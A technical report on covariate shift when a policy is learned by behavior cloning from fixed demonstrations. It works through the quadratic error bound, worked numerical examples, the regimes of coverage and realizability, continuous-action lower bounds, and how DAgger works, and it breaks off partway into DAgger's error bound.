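# Handling covariate shift when a policy is learned from fixed demonstrations and the expert cannot be asked again

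## Why a copied policy drifts away from its training data

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The expert may be a person driving a van or a planning program too slow to run live. Reinforcement learning requires someone to supply a numerical reward for good and bad behavior. Imitation learning instead uses the discrepancy between the system's behavior and the expert's as its learning signal (Santana, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). Engineers can therefore train on stored data without running the system in the world.

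When a copied policy acts, each action changes what it observes next, so a small error can carry it into a situation the expert never got into, where it has no example to follow. The standard solution is to ask the expert what to do there. This is often impractical because the expert has left, the recordings came from another company, or people answer such questions badly. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that a person who labels a moving robot's states has to produce fast control commands without those commands affecting the robot.

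### What cloning optimizes

A state describes the situation at one moment. For a car, this includes its position in the lane, its speed, and the color of the light ahead. An action is what the controller does in response to the state. A real system usually gets only an observation of the state, such as a camera image, but much of the theory ignores the difference. A policy π maps the current state to an action or a distribution over actions. The horizon T is the number of steps in one run of the task. A demonstration is a recorded run of the expert policy πᴱ, in which each state is paired with the action the expert took there. The state distribution of a policy is how often the policy visits each state, averaged over a run.

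Behavior cloning is the plainest way to use demonstrations. It treats them as a supervised learning problem, with states as inputs and expert actions as correct answers:

π̂ = arg min over π in Π of E[ ℓ(π(s), a) ], with (s, a) drawn from D

Here D is the set of recorded pairs, Π is the class of candidate policies (say, all settings of the weights of one neural network), and ℓ is a loss that measures disagreement between the policy and the expert. When there are only a few discrete actions, ℓ can be the 0-1 loss, which is 0 if the policy picks the same action as the expert and 1 otherwise. For steering angles or joint torques, ℓ is usually the squared difference. The result π̂ is the cloned policy.

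The expectation is over states that the expert visited, but an engineer cares about the same loss over the states that π̂ visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state this as the real goal and explain why nobody can minimize it directly. The state distribution depends on the policy being learned, and when the environment's dynamics are unknown, the only way to sample from that distribution is to run the policy.

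Held-out error is the error on expert states that the engineer kept out of training. Closed-loop error is the error when the policy acts and its actions determine what it sees next. In most supervised learning, low held-out error is good evidence of low error in use because both sets of inputs come from the same distribution, but that assumption fails when the policy acts.

Statisticians call a predictor's inputs covariates. Covariate shift occurs when the inputs follow a different distribution in use than in training, while the right answer for each input stays the same. The correct steering for a van half a meter left of center is the same on the road as in the recordings, but the recordings contain few vans in that position. Covariate shift usually has an outside cause, such as moving a medical classifier to another hospital, but a cloned policy produces its own new inputs, and a worse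 policy produces more of them.

### How one error leads to the next

Spencer and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a car approaching a yellow light. A human driver choosing between throttle and brake may consider the timing of the light, the pedestrians and his or her own previous action. In the recordings, the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly because people hold a pedal down for many consecutive frames, so a policy that receives it as an input will rely on it heavily. On the road, that input comes from the policy instead of the expert. If the policy brakes once by mistake, that action becomes the input for its next decision, and it keeps braking where the expert would have driven on.

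A policy can have low held-out error and still fail when it controls the car. Suppose the driver switches pedals once in every hundred frames. A policy that only repeats the previous action would have a held-out error of only 1 percent, but it would never start to brake.

Removing the previous action from a policy's inputs blocks only one of the two ways its past actions can influence it. Spencer and colleagues distinguish direct feedback, where the policy conditions on its past actions, from indirect feedback, where past actions change the state that the policy takes as input. For example, braking slows a car, so a policy that sees the car's speed can still infer that it recently braked. They cite driving studies from 2006 to 2019 that encountered versions of this problem in steering, in braking, and in the link between speed and desired acceleration. They add that smooth control often requires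 some dependence on past actions.

Researchers disagree about what to call this failure. In 2019, De Haan and colleagues attributed it to the policy misidentifying the causes of the expert's actions. Spencer and colleagues reply that the policy could observe every relevant variable in the experiments in question, so there was no hidden confounder, and that cloning would have recovered the expert's policy given unlimited and sufficiently varied data. They attribute the failure to ordinary covariate shift, made worse by feedback and by either too little data or a poorly suited policy class.

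People usually trace the first observation of the problem to ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small network that steered a modified Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University at the end of the 1980s. The first ALVINN, however, did not imitate a driver. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road images and computed for each the turn that would bring the van back to the center of the road. The image generator varied the van's position relative to the road center at random, so many of the training images showed the road from an off-center position. After training, the network chose a curvature within two output units of the correct one on about 90 percent of new artificial images. Pomerleau considered the next test, driving along a simulated road, more informative, and the network covered several miles of it without straying. On a real path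 through the campus woods, it drove 400 meters at half a meter per second.

He gave the warning when describing how he hoped to train the network next, on real images while a person drove. The network, he wrote, "must not solely be shown examples of accurate driving, but also how to recover" after a mistake. A good driver stays near the middle of the road and so never shows the network how to recover.

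That first report also contains an earlier, simpler case of the braking car's problem. One input unit held the network's previous estimate of whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and one output unit gave the new estimate. Since the answer rarely changes from one image to the next, the network could have learned to copy the input to the output. Pomerleau fed the input unit random values early in training to prevent this.

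*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how Pomerleau made up for the missing recoveries when he moved to human driving. He used software to shift each camera image sideways in quarter-meter steps, seven to the left and seven to the right, which gave fourteen extra views from a van up to 1.75 meters out of position. For each view, he corrected the driver's steering to undo the displacement. He also kept a buffer of 200 road scenes so that the network wouldn't lose its ability to steer through curves during a long straight stretch. With about five minutes of a person's driving, the network could steer at up to 20 miles per hour. The method worked because the geometry was simple enough for a program to compute both what the camera would have seen and what the driver should have done. Neither is easy to compute for a robot hand that has knocked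 over a cup.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on the damage. They showed that the gap between a cloned policy and its expert can grow with the square of the horizon. Let each step of the task cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of a run under policy π. Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. Then, in the form in which Ross and colleagues restate the theorem a year later,

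J(π̂) ≤ J(πᴱ) + T²ε

The proof, which *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) reproduces in an appendix, splits each run at the policy's first mistake and assumes the worst about every later step. If εₜ is the probability of a wrong action at step t on the states the expert reaches at that step, then ε is the average of ε₁ to ε_T.

Until the policy makes its first mistake, it does exactly what the expert would have done, so it reaches only states the expert also reaches and incurs the same costs. The probability that the first mistake happens at step t is at most εₜ, because the runs with no earlier mistake are only some of the runs over which εₜ is measured. The probability of a mistake by step t is therefore at most the sum ε₁ + … + εₜ.

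From the first mistake onward, the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at every step. The excess cost at step t is then at most the probability that a mistake has happened by then, and the excess over the whole run is at most

Σₜ (ε₁ + … + εₜ) ≤ T · (ε₁ + … + ε_T) = T · Tε = T²ε

One factor of T counts the opportunities to make the first mistake. The other counts the steps left to pay for it.

The bound depends on which states are used to measure ε. Spencer and colleagues restate the theorem but measure ε on the states the cloned policy visits. If the cost is the number of wrong actions, an error rate of ε on those states gives Tε wrong actions by definition, with no T² factor. The original theorem is useful because its ε is the error on the expert's states, which held-out data can estimate.

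The second factor of T also depends on how the task penalizes failure. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) analyzes a case in which a run is scored only as pass or fail at the last step. A run can then fail only once, however early the mistake occurs, so the bound drops to order Tε. The failure rate on such a task should grow roughly in proportion to the horizon. The bound grows with T² when each further step off the path adds harm, as it does for a car in the wrong lane.

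Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems a cloned policy's extra cost does grow quadratically. The course notes *Imitation Learning* (Vodrahalli, 2017) give a toy example. In each round, a player sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 and has to press one of two buttons. In the first round, the right button is the one in the picture. After that, it is the exclusive-or of the picture and the previous right button. This means it matches the picture if the previous answer was 0 and is the opposite if the previous answer was 1. The player can only infer the previous answer from his or her own last press. A learner who has mastered the rule but slips once will therefore apply it to a wrong input and press the wrong button in every round until a second slip happens to cancel the first. Because the expert never errs, the recordings contain no examples of recovering from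 a mistake.

### A run of one hundred steps

If a policy has the same chance of error, ε = 0.001, at each of the T = 100 steps in held-out demonstrations, its accuracy is 99.9 percent, which would look excellent in most of machine learning. The cost in this example is the number of wrong actions.

Suppose first that the policy recovers immediately from any mistake, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. The expected number of mistakes per run is then Tε = 0.1.

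Now suppose that it never recovers, and that every action after the first mistake is wrong too. The probability that the policy has slipped by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, and the expected number of mistakes is the sum of this over all steps:

T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ)/ε ≈ 4.9

The held-out error is the same in both cases, but the closed-loop error differs by a factor of almost fifty. The theorem's upper bound is T²ε = 10. For shorter and longer tasks, still with ε = 0.001, the same calculation gives these expected numbers of mistakes.

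| Horizon T | Recovers at once | Never recovers | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

The bound in the last row is useless because a run of 1,000 steps cannot contain more than 1,000 mistakes. This is true whenever ε is at least 1/T. If nothing is known about recovery, guaranteeing no more than 0.1 extra mistakes in 100 steps requires ε to be at most 0.00001, a hundred times lower than in the example.

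The gap between 4.9 and 10 comes from when the errors occur. If the policy errs with probability 0.1 at the first step and never afterwards on the expert's states, its average error is still 0.001. But a tenth of all runs go wrong from the first step, and the expected number of mistakes is exactly 10. Average held-out error cannot distinguish this policy from one that spreads its errors evenly. Reporting held-out error at each step, or at least separately for the early part of the task, would show the difference and requires no extra data.

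Hardly any run has close to the average of 4.9 mistakes. About 90 percent of runs have none, and the rest have about 51 each. Ten trial runs would all be free of mistakes more than a third of the time, so a short, successful test is weak evidence that a policy can recover from a mistake.

Most real tasks lie between these two extremes. A van that drifts a little may still see a road much like the one in its recordings, but a policy that drops a cup can't recover. Under other assumptions, the number of mistakes can grow more slowly than quadratically with the length of the run or, in continuous control, exponentially. In the example, at least, halving ε would prevent about 2.4 mistakes per run for the policy that never recovers, and teaching it to recover at once would prevent 4.8.

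### What is available besides the expert

To recover, a policy needs information about states the expert did not visit, and this can come from four sources. Papers on imitation learning are often unclear about which of these a method needs, and a phrase like "without an interactive expert" rules out only one.

An expert query is a request, made after the recording has ended, for the action the expert would take in a given state. DAgger, the best-known interactive method, relies on such queries for the states the learner reaches, as do the two algorithms that Ross and Bagnell proposed alongside their bound. This report focuses on methods that use no expert queries.

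Engineers can run the policy in the real environment and record the states it reaches and the outcomes. These trials do not provide the correct actions for those states, and they may be unacceptable on a public road or in a hospital.

A simulator lets engineers run the policy as often as they like at no physical risk. The approach of Spencer and colleagues uses stored demonstrations and a high-fidelity simulator to find out which states the policy visits, without querying the expert again. A team that has the recordings but no simulator cannot use it. Making a simulator realistic enough can also be difficult. When Pomerleau's artificial roads curved less than the real test road, his network failed at sharp bends, and he judged that multi-lane or off-road driving would require prohibitively complex image generators. In his first system, the program that drew the roads also supplied the correct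 steering for every image because it had the position of the road's center, which amounts to unlimited expert queries. Most simulators can show what happens after an action, but not what the expert would have done.

Supplementary data are transitions recorded from other policies, usually worse than the expert, such as earlier versions of the controller or novice drivers. They can cover states outside the expert's trajectories and show what happened after various actions there. But the actions are not guaranteed to be good, and a policy cloned from all the data would copy the bad ones too.

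A learned dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. Engineers build it from the demonstrations and any supplementary data they have, so it is not a further kind of access, and it can be badly wrong where those data are sparse. A method that trains inside such a model therefore requires less than one that assumes a simulator, but it can fail in more ways.

The following sections label each method by which of the other three it uses: real trials, a simulator or supplementary data. Pomerleau's image shifting uses none of them, only the demonstrations and enough knowledge of cameras and steering to compute the missing examples.

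## When demonstrations alone are enough and when they cannot be

An engineer should find out whether plain behavior cloning is enough before trying anything more elaborate. The T²ε bound doesn't settle this, because it describes the worst task for a given error rate, and cloned policies have often worked well. Spencer and colleagues sort tasks into three regimes by whether the expert is realizable, meaning some policy in the class Π behaves exactly as the expert does, and whether the expert visits the states the cloned policy will reach. They assume unlimited demonstrations, so their regimes concern only the errors that more data would not remove.

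### Three regimes

In the easy regime, the expert is realizable. With enough data, training drives the error ε on the expert's states to zero, and a policy that makes no errors on those states never leaves them. The advice is to collect as much data as possible and use a broad policy class.

An expert can be unrealizable because the network is too small, because the optimizer or a regularizer stops it short of the best fit, or because the expert used information that the policy doesn't get. A driver may brake for a siren that no camera records. Some error then remains however many demonstrations there are, and its cost depends on coverage. Spencer and colleagues measure coverage by a density ratio. If d(s) is how often a policy visits state s at a given step, they ask whether some finite number C satisfies

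d_π̂(s) / d_πᴱ(s) ≤ C for every state s

In what they call the Goldilocks regime, the expert is not realizable but such a C exists. The expert gets into every kind of trouble that the cloned policy gets into, if only rarely, so the demonstrations contain some recoveries. Cloning then satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(πᴱ) + min(TCuε, T²ε)

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. The proof is short. The policy's error rate on its own states is at most C times its error rate on the expert's states, so at most Cε on average. Each error costs at most u. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, shows that the excess cost of a run is the sum of these expected costs over the T steps, which gives TCuε. The older bound T²ε still holds, so the smaller of the two applies.

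In the earlier task of 100 steps with ε = 0.001, the excess cost is at most 1 instead of 10 if the policy visits no state more than 5 times as often as the expert (C = 5) and a wrong action adds at most 2 to the total cost (u = 2). If C is 50, Cu equals T and the bound is no better than the original 10. A very skilled expert makes C large. If the expert lets the gripper slip in one run out of a thousand and the cloned policy does so in one out of ten, C is at least 100.

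A low u doesn't help by itself. Spencer and colleagues describe a small task in which one correct action undoes any mistake, yet cloning can still accumulate error on the order of T²ε because the policy never learned which action that is.

In the hard regime, the expert is not realizable and never visits some of the states that the policy reaches, so no finite C exists. "Feedback in Imitation Learning: The Three Regimes of Covariate Shift" argues that an excess cost of order T²ε is then inevitable unless the expert can be queried again. The paper speculates that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice, but it does not measure C on any real task. Its ALICE algorithms, which need a simulator, are designed for that regime.

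### What the usual benchmarks test

Published successes of cloning are weaker evidence than they look, because the standard test tasks are mostly in the easy regime. Spencer and colleagues trained experts by reinforcement learning on common simulated control tasks, recorded 25 runs of each expert, and cloned the experts from those runs. The table gives the average reward over seven random seeds on five of the tasks, where higher is better.

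| Task | Expert | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 |
| Hopper | 3554 ± 216 | 3258 ± 396 |
| Walker2d | 5496 ± 89 | 5349 ± 634 |
| HalfCheetah | 4487 ± 164 | 4605 ± 143 |
| Ant | 4186 ± 1081 | 3353 ± 1801 |

Spencer's group concludes that cloning stays within the expert's margin in nearly every case. This slightly overstates the results on Hopper and Walker2d, and on Ant the clone's average is a fifth lower than the expert's. On Walker2d, the clone's results also vary seven times as much as the expert's. Still, none of these results looks like quadratically compounding error. Where other researchers had reported poor results for cloning, the group repeated the experiments with stronger optimization and different policy classes and got reasonable results.

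A neural-network expert that sees exactly what the learner sees and never tires is about as realizable as an expert can be, unlike a human demonstrator. Even on these tasks, a poor choice of inputs brings back some of the trouble: when the policy also received its previous action, the Walker2d score fell from 5349 to 4451. Beating cloning on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that a method will suit a team's own task. Spencer and colleagues call for benchmarks in which the expert and learner come from different model classes and the expert still covers the relevant states.

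### Discrete actions: how the horizon can drop out

Real datasets are finite, so even a realizable expert leaves some error, and the practical question is how many demonstrations a long task needs. For discrete actions the answer can be much better than T² suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy according to the probability π(a | s) that it gave to the expert's action:

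π̂ = arg min over π in Π of Σ log(1 / π(a | s)), summed over every step of every demonstration

Language models train on this loss, as do most classifiers. Suppose there are n demonstrations, the expert is deterministic and realizable, the class contains |Π| candidate policies, and the total cost of a run lies between 0 and R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π̂) − J(πᴱ) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

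The horizon T does not appear on the right-hand side. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, that side is about 0.14R. If a run either succeeds or fails, so that R = 1, the cloned policy fails at most 14 percentage points more often than the expert, whether a run has 50 steps or 5,000.

But the bound can still depend on T through R or the size of the policy class. If the policy can lose up to 1 at every step, R = T and the bound grows linearly. If the engineer fits a separate policy for each time step instead of reusing one network, log|Π| grows in proportion to T. The bounds scale as follows, where κ is the logarithm of the number of candidate policies (for a single step, in the right-hand column).

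| | One policy reused at every step | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of a run at most R | Rκ/n | TRκ/n |
| Up to 1 per step, so R = T | Tκ/n | T²κ/n |

Nearly all applied work reuses one network, which puts it in the middle column.

The proof removes the extra factor by counting runs instead of steps. Let q be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at least once in a run. If the expert is deterministic, q is the same whether measured on the expert's runs or the policy's own, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement, so covariate shift doesn't affect it. A run without a disagreement has the same total cost as the expert's, and any other run adds at most R, so the expected excess cost is at most Rq. Log-loss training on n runs reduces q to the order of log|Π|/n.

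In the earlier example, with a 0.001 chance of error at each of 100 steps, q is about 0.095 and the excess cost is at most about 9.5. A policy that is wrong at every step in one run out of 1,000, and never wrong in the others, has the same per-step error rate, but its q is 0.001 and its excess cost is at most 0.1.

The result is fragile in three places.

The most important condition is realizability, meaning that the policy class contains the expert. If the best policy in the class still disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of steps, cloning with the 0-1 loss can perform worse than the expert by an amount of order RT(log|Π|/n + ε), and Foster and colleagues note that this bound is tight in general. For log-loss, they obtain a bound that does not include T by assuming that some policy in the class is close to the expert over whole runs, a much stronger assumption than closeness at each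 step.

The choice of loss matters less than the result might suggest, because minimizing the 0-1 loss gives the same rate when every candidate policy is deterministic and one of them fits the data perfectly. Log-loss tolerates imperfect optimization better, but part of that advantage arises because the log-loss shortfall is counted over a whole run, while the 0-1 shortfall is averaged per step.

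The guarantee also weakens if the expert is inconsistent, for example by sometimes passing an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. The bound on excess cost then shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. If each of the T steps can cost up to 1 unit, the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed excess cost grows with T² in the worst case, but only with T if no single action changes the outcome by more than a constant amount.

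Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps on Walker2d and the Atari game Beamrider, rescaling rewards so that the expert's total stayed at 1. The reward gap between expert and clone stayed roughly flat on Walker2d and narrowed slightly on Beamrider, perhaps because longer runs contain more examples. They tested the easier case, in which the learner can represent the expert's policy (realizability), by giving both the same network architecture. A third task, closing a string of nested brackets in the right order, got harder with length. The expert network for long strings was more complex by their measure, so the learner's policy class had to grow. On Walker2d with squared-error training, policies with nearly the same held-out loss earned quite different rewards.

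An earlier result seems to contradict this. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved that for every learner there is a task with |S| states on which the excess cost is at least of order |S|T²/n, even if the expert is deterministic and answers queries during the n runs. Cloning achieves that rate, so no other algorithm can improve on it in the worst case. The bound holds because some states never come up in training, and the learner doesn't know what the expert would do in them or where any action leads. In a hard enough task, every visit to such a state leads to high cost for the rest of the run.

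The two results are consistent because Rajaraman and colleagues let the expert follow a different rule at every time step. The expert's action in a state at step 10 then carries no information about its action there at step 11, so the learner has T times as many facts to learn (the right-hand column of the table). The quadratic lower bound does not apply to an ordinary network applied to the current observation, but the linear growth remains. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which every algorithm, with or without expert queries, has an excess cost of order T/n when each step can cost up to 1.

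Rajaraman and colleagues also show that cloning perfectly solves, from a single demonstration, the example that Ross and Bagnell used to show that the T² bound is tight. Contrary to a common reading, the example shows what happens to a policy with error ε, not that a learner must end up with such a policy. They also show that when the learner knows the dynamics exactly and the expert is deterministic, the excess cost falls to at most the order of |S|T^1.5/n. Their algorithm copies the expert wherever it has an example and elsewhere chooses actions that make the overall distribution of states match the expert's.

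### Continuous actions: why close is not good enough

A steering angle can take infinitely many values, and a learner will almost never hit the expert's exactly. This breaks the argument about whole runs at its first step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a simple case: a learner estimates an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1, whose output changes no faster than its input, from n exact samples. Its typical error shrinks like 1/n. But in the worst case the probability that it outputs exactly the right value at a new point is zero. In the earlier terms, q is 1 for every policy that one could learn, and the bound Rq is useless. Switching to log-loss doesn't help, because for a deterministic expert the closeness that its guarantee relies on is also all-or-nothing. Rounding the actions to a grid makes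 exact matches possible, but it leaves a rounding error that can itself compound. (Walker2d has continuous actions, so its flat curve is an encouraging observation and not a consequence of the theorem.)

Whether demonstrations are enough can depend on whether a small deviation grows or dies out. Suppose the state is one number s, the next state is s′ = 0.5s + a, and the expert always plays a = 0, so every deviation halves at each step. Suppose also that the demonstrations all lie within 0.001 of zero, and that the cloned policy has learned a = 0.7s. On the demonstrated states, its action is never wrong by more than 0.0007. But under this policy the next state is s′ = 1.2s, so a deviation of 0.01 grows to 0.06 after 10 steps, 0.95 after 25 and about 91 after 50. If the policy had learned a = 0.3s instead, the next state would be s′ = 0.8s and the deviation would die out. Both policies have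 held-out error close to zero on states like those in the demonstrations, so that error can barely be used to tell whether a policy's deviations will grow.

This illustration is simpler than what Simchowitz and colleagues prove. In the illustration, one demonstration that started well away from zero would correct the slope, and doing nothing would always be safe. Simchowitz and colleagues show that exponential growth can be unavoidable for a whole family of policies, whatever the training method.

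Their setting looks harmless. The dynamics are deterministic, smooth and unknown to the learner. They are also stable in a strong sense: for any two starting states s₁ and s̃₁ and any two action sequences,

‖sₜ₊₁ − s̃ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Bρᵗ‖s₁ − s̃₁‖ + Σₖ Bρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖aₖ − ãₖ‖

for constants B ≥ 1 and ρ < 1, with the sum running over steps 1 to t. The effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. This holds for the system alone and for the system under the expert's control. The policies they consider are "simple": the action depends only on the current state, its average varies smoothly with the state, and any added noise is the same everywhere. A standard network trained on squared error, with a smooth activation function, is a typical example.

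For such a family of tasks, a learner can get the error on the expert's states, summed over a run, down to the order of some εₙ that shrinks as n grows. But for every algorithm that outputs simple policies, there is a task in the family on which the excess cost is at least a constant times

min(1.05ᵀ εₙ, 1/(ML²))

where L limits how steeply the policy's average action can change with the state and M limits how sharply that slope can change. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 11 at 50 steps, 130 at 100 and 17,000 at 200. Put differently, every 14 extra steps double the damage. If εₙ shrinks like 1/√n, one of the rates that the theorem covers, the team needs four times as many demonstrations to make up for those 14 steps. A second theorem shows that such errors occur with constant probability, so they aren't confined to freak runs.

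### Two systems that fit the same data

The proof works by giving the learner two candidate systems that the demonstrations cannot distinguish. With one choice of the free parameter in the construction by Simchowitz and colleagues, the state is a pair (x, y), the action is a pair (a₁, a₂), and the candidates are:

- System 1: x′ = 1.5x + 0.75y + a₁ and y′ = −0.75x + a₂. Its expert plays a₁ = −1.5x − 0.75y and a₂ = 0.75x.
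- System 2: x′ = −0.875x + 0.75y + a₁ and y′ = a₂. Its expert plays a₁ = 0.875x − 0.75y and a₂ = 0.

Both systems settle to zero if nobody acts, and each expert brings its own system to zero in one step. If every demonstration starts with x = 0, both experts play a₁ = −0.75y and a₂ = 0, and both systems go to zero, so the recordings are identical.

A policy that copies this behavior has the form a₁ = kx − 0.75y, and the data don't determine k. Under this policy, x′ = (1.5 + k)x in system 1 and x′ = (k − 0.875)x in system 2. Deviations in x shrink in system 1 only if k is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in system 2 only if k is between −0.125 and 1.875. No value of k satisfies both conditions, and even the best compromise, k = −0.3125, lets deviations grow by about 19 percent per step in either system.

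In system 1, a positive x pushes y down, and a negative y pulls x back. The copied action −0.75y cancels exactly that pull, so imitation makes a stable system unstable. The expert avoids this because it also corrects x directly, but no demonstration shows that correction. A learner could keep both systems stable by doing nothing instead of copying the expert's response to y, but then it would fail to imitate the expert. The term 1/(ML²) in the bound reflects that failure.

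In the full construction, the learner's first action moves x away from zero in half the runs. These runs start in another region of the state space, where the expert's first action must cancel a complicated nonlinear function. The expert cancels it exactly and lands at zero, but the learner misses by about εₙ in the x direction, and this error then grows.

The argument holds however the learner chose k. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a cost function from the demonstrations and then optimizes a policy for it. Offline reinforcement learning trains on recorded transitions together with their costs. If either method has only the expert's runs, it receives the same recordings from both systems and has to output one policy for both. Knowing the true cost function doesn't help, because Simchowitz and colleagues use the same cost for every task in the family. The theorem doesn't cover methods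 that interact further with the environment or use supplementary data. In the pair above, a single recorded transition from a state with x ≠ 0 would be enough to identify the system.

The bound doesn't apply when the learner knows the dynamics, for the same reason. The learner could then discard every policy that fails to stabilize the actual system. The expert's own policy passes this test, so good candidates remain. Any policy that meets the stability condition above has an excess cost of at most (2 + L)B/(1 − ρ) times its error on the expert's states, with no exponential factor. The search may require a lot of computation. A dynamics model fitted only to the expert's runs doesn't count as knowing the dynamics, since those runs fit both systems equally well.

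Simchowitz and colleagues also tested their construction experimentally. During a single training run on 32-step tasks, a cloned network's held-out loss fell while its closed-loop performance worsened. In longer runs, random actions did better than every learned policy because the system damps them. Diffusion policies and action chunking, which aren't simple in the theorem's sense, outperformed ordinary cloning.

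### Unstable systems and well-spread data

If the system is unstable when left alone, like a drone or a balancing robot, no form of policy is safe in general. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that every algorithm, even one whose policies are random, abrupt or dependent on the whole history, has an excess cost of at least a constant times min(2ᵀεₙ, 1) on some task. With εₙ = 0.001, the first term reaches 1 after ten steps. In these tasks, the expert stabilizes the system and the learner could achieve a low error on the expert's states.

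The theorem requires many state dimensions, about 8 log(2T), which is 43 for a run of 100 steps. In one dimension, a learner can sometimes keep errors from growing. If the only unknown is whether the system multiplies the state by 2 or by −2, a policy with memory can infer the sign from one transition and cancel the effect from then on. With enough dimensions, the errors grow before the policy can learn about all the unknown directions.

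These are worst cases over tasks and data, and one property of the data removes them. Simchowitz and colleagues call a distribution of states well-spread if it has a probability density, if the logarithm of that density changes at a limited rate over some convex region, and if nearly all states lie well inside that region. Suppose that the expert's states are well-spread at every step after the first, that the expert stabilizes the system, that both policies are deterministic, smooth and bounded, and that the held-out error is already below a certain threshold. Then plain cloning has an excess cost of at most a constant times

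T · (held-out error summed over the run + √η)

where η is the small share of states near or beyond the edge of the region. The constant grows with the number of dimensions and becomes large if the expert only barely stabilizes the system. But nothing grows exponentially with T, even if the system is unstable on its own.

Spread in the demonstrated states helps because it makes a wrong slope visible. In the one-number example, if the demonstrated states are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a policy with a slope error of 0.7 has a typical error of about 0.4, which is too large for anyone to accept. Random noise in the expert's actions during recording can produce this spread, provided that the actions can push the state in every direction. A flawless expert who follows the same path every time produces data with little spread.

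The expert is realizable in all of these constructions. So for continuous actions, the easy regime is as easy as Spencer and colleagues describe only when data are unlimited. With a finite dataset, coverage matters even if the network could represent the expert perfectly.

### Placing a task

A practitioner can first test realizability by training the policy on a quarter of the demonstrations, then half, then all of them, and plotting the held-out error. If the expert is realizable and consistent, the error should keep falling towards zero. If it levels off, the practitioner should try a larger network and longer training before drawing conclusions, since Spencer's group found that weak optimization explained some of the poor results others had reported. If the plateau remains, the next step is to look for pairs of nearly identical observations in which the expert acted differently. If adding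 a sensor or a few past frames distinguishes the observations in each pair, the policy lacked information, but if no added input does, the expert is probably inconsistent.

If the actions are discrete and the expert is consistent, the fraction of held-out runs in which the policy ever disagrees with the expert estimates q, and the excess cost is at most Rq. With no disagreement in m independent runs, q is below about 3/m with 95 percent confidence, so 300 clean runs put it below 1 percent. Keeping the excess under 0.1 on a 100-step task with up to 1 unit of cost per step (R = 100) would take 3,000 clean runs. That is a lot, but the test needs no simulator or real trials. The runs must start from the same range of conditions that the policy will face in use.

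That count is meaningless for continuous actions, where two other properties matter. The first is what the system does if nobody acts for a second. A robot arm with good brakes stays where it is, while a drone may fall. The second is how widely the demonstrated states spread around their typical path in each direction. In a direction with almost no variation, the data do not determine how the policy will respond to a deviation. Narrow data are a warning even for a stable system, and for an unstable one they are a good reason not to rely on cloning over a long horizon.

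The density ratio C is harder to check because it depends on which states the policy visits. With a simulator or some real trials, one can run the policy and measure how far its states are from the nearest demonstrated ones. Without either, the best available evidence is whether the recordings contain mistakes of the kind the policy is likely to make, followed by recoveries. Someone who knows the task can also estimate u, the cost that one bad action would add if the expert took over immediately. If one bad action would break a cup, for example, then u is close to the cost of a failed run, and good coverage of later states will not help much.

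Trials or a simulator also make it possible to measure how the excess cost grows with the length of the run, by running the policy for T, 2T and 4T steps. If each step can add to the cost, doubling the length should roughly double the excess cost when errors stay contained. If the excess cost quadruples, mistakes are compounding, and if it grows faster still, the policy is probably destabilizing the system.

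## What asking the expert again would buy

The standard remedy for covariate shift is to ask the expert again, which a team without access to the expert cannot do. The team can still study that remedy to learn what it is missing and on which tasks this makes little difference.

### How DAgger works

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the interactive method that Ross and colleagues proposed in 2011. It works in rounds:

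1. The expert performs the task, and the engineer clones a first policy from the recordings.
2. The engineer runs the current policy and records the states it reaches.
3. For each of these states, the expert gives the action he or she would have taken there.
4. The engineer adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

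The system uses the expert's answers in step 3 only as training labels, not to choose actions during the run. In an optional variant, it executes the expert's action with probability β at each step and the learner's action otherwise, and β shrinks each round. This keeps poor early policies from filling the dataset with states that a better policy would never visit.

DAgger's first tests were in video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person supplied about 1,000 labels per round for a linear controller that steered from the screen image. Training the cloned controller on more expert laps did not reduce how often it fell off the track, because the laps were nearly identical. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck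 right in front of one, a position absent from the recordings. DAgger's early policies got stuck there too, but the expert then labeled those states, and later policies learned to get free.

### What one wrong action costs

Let ε now be the learner's error rate on the states it visits itself. As before, u is the largest added cost of one wrong action under expert takeover. Then

J(π̂) ≤ J(πᴱ) + uTε

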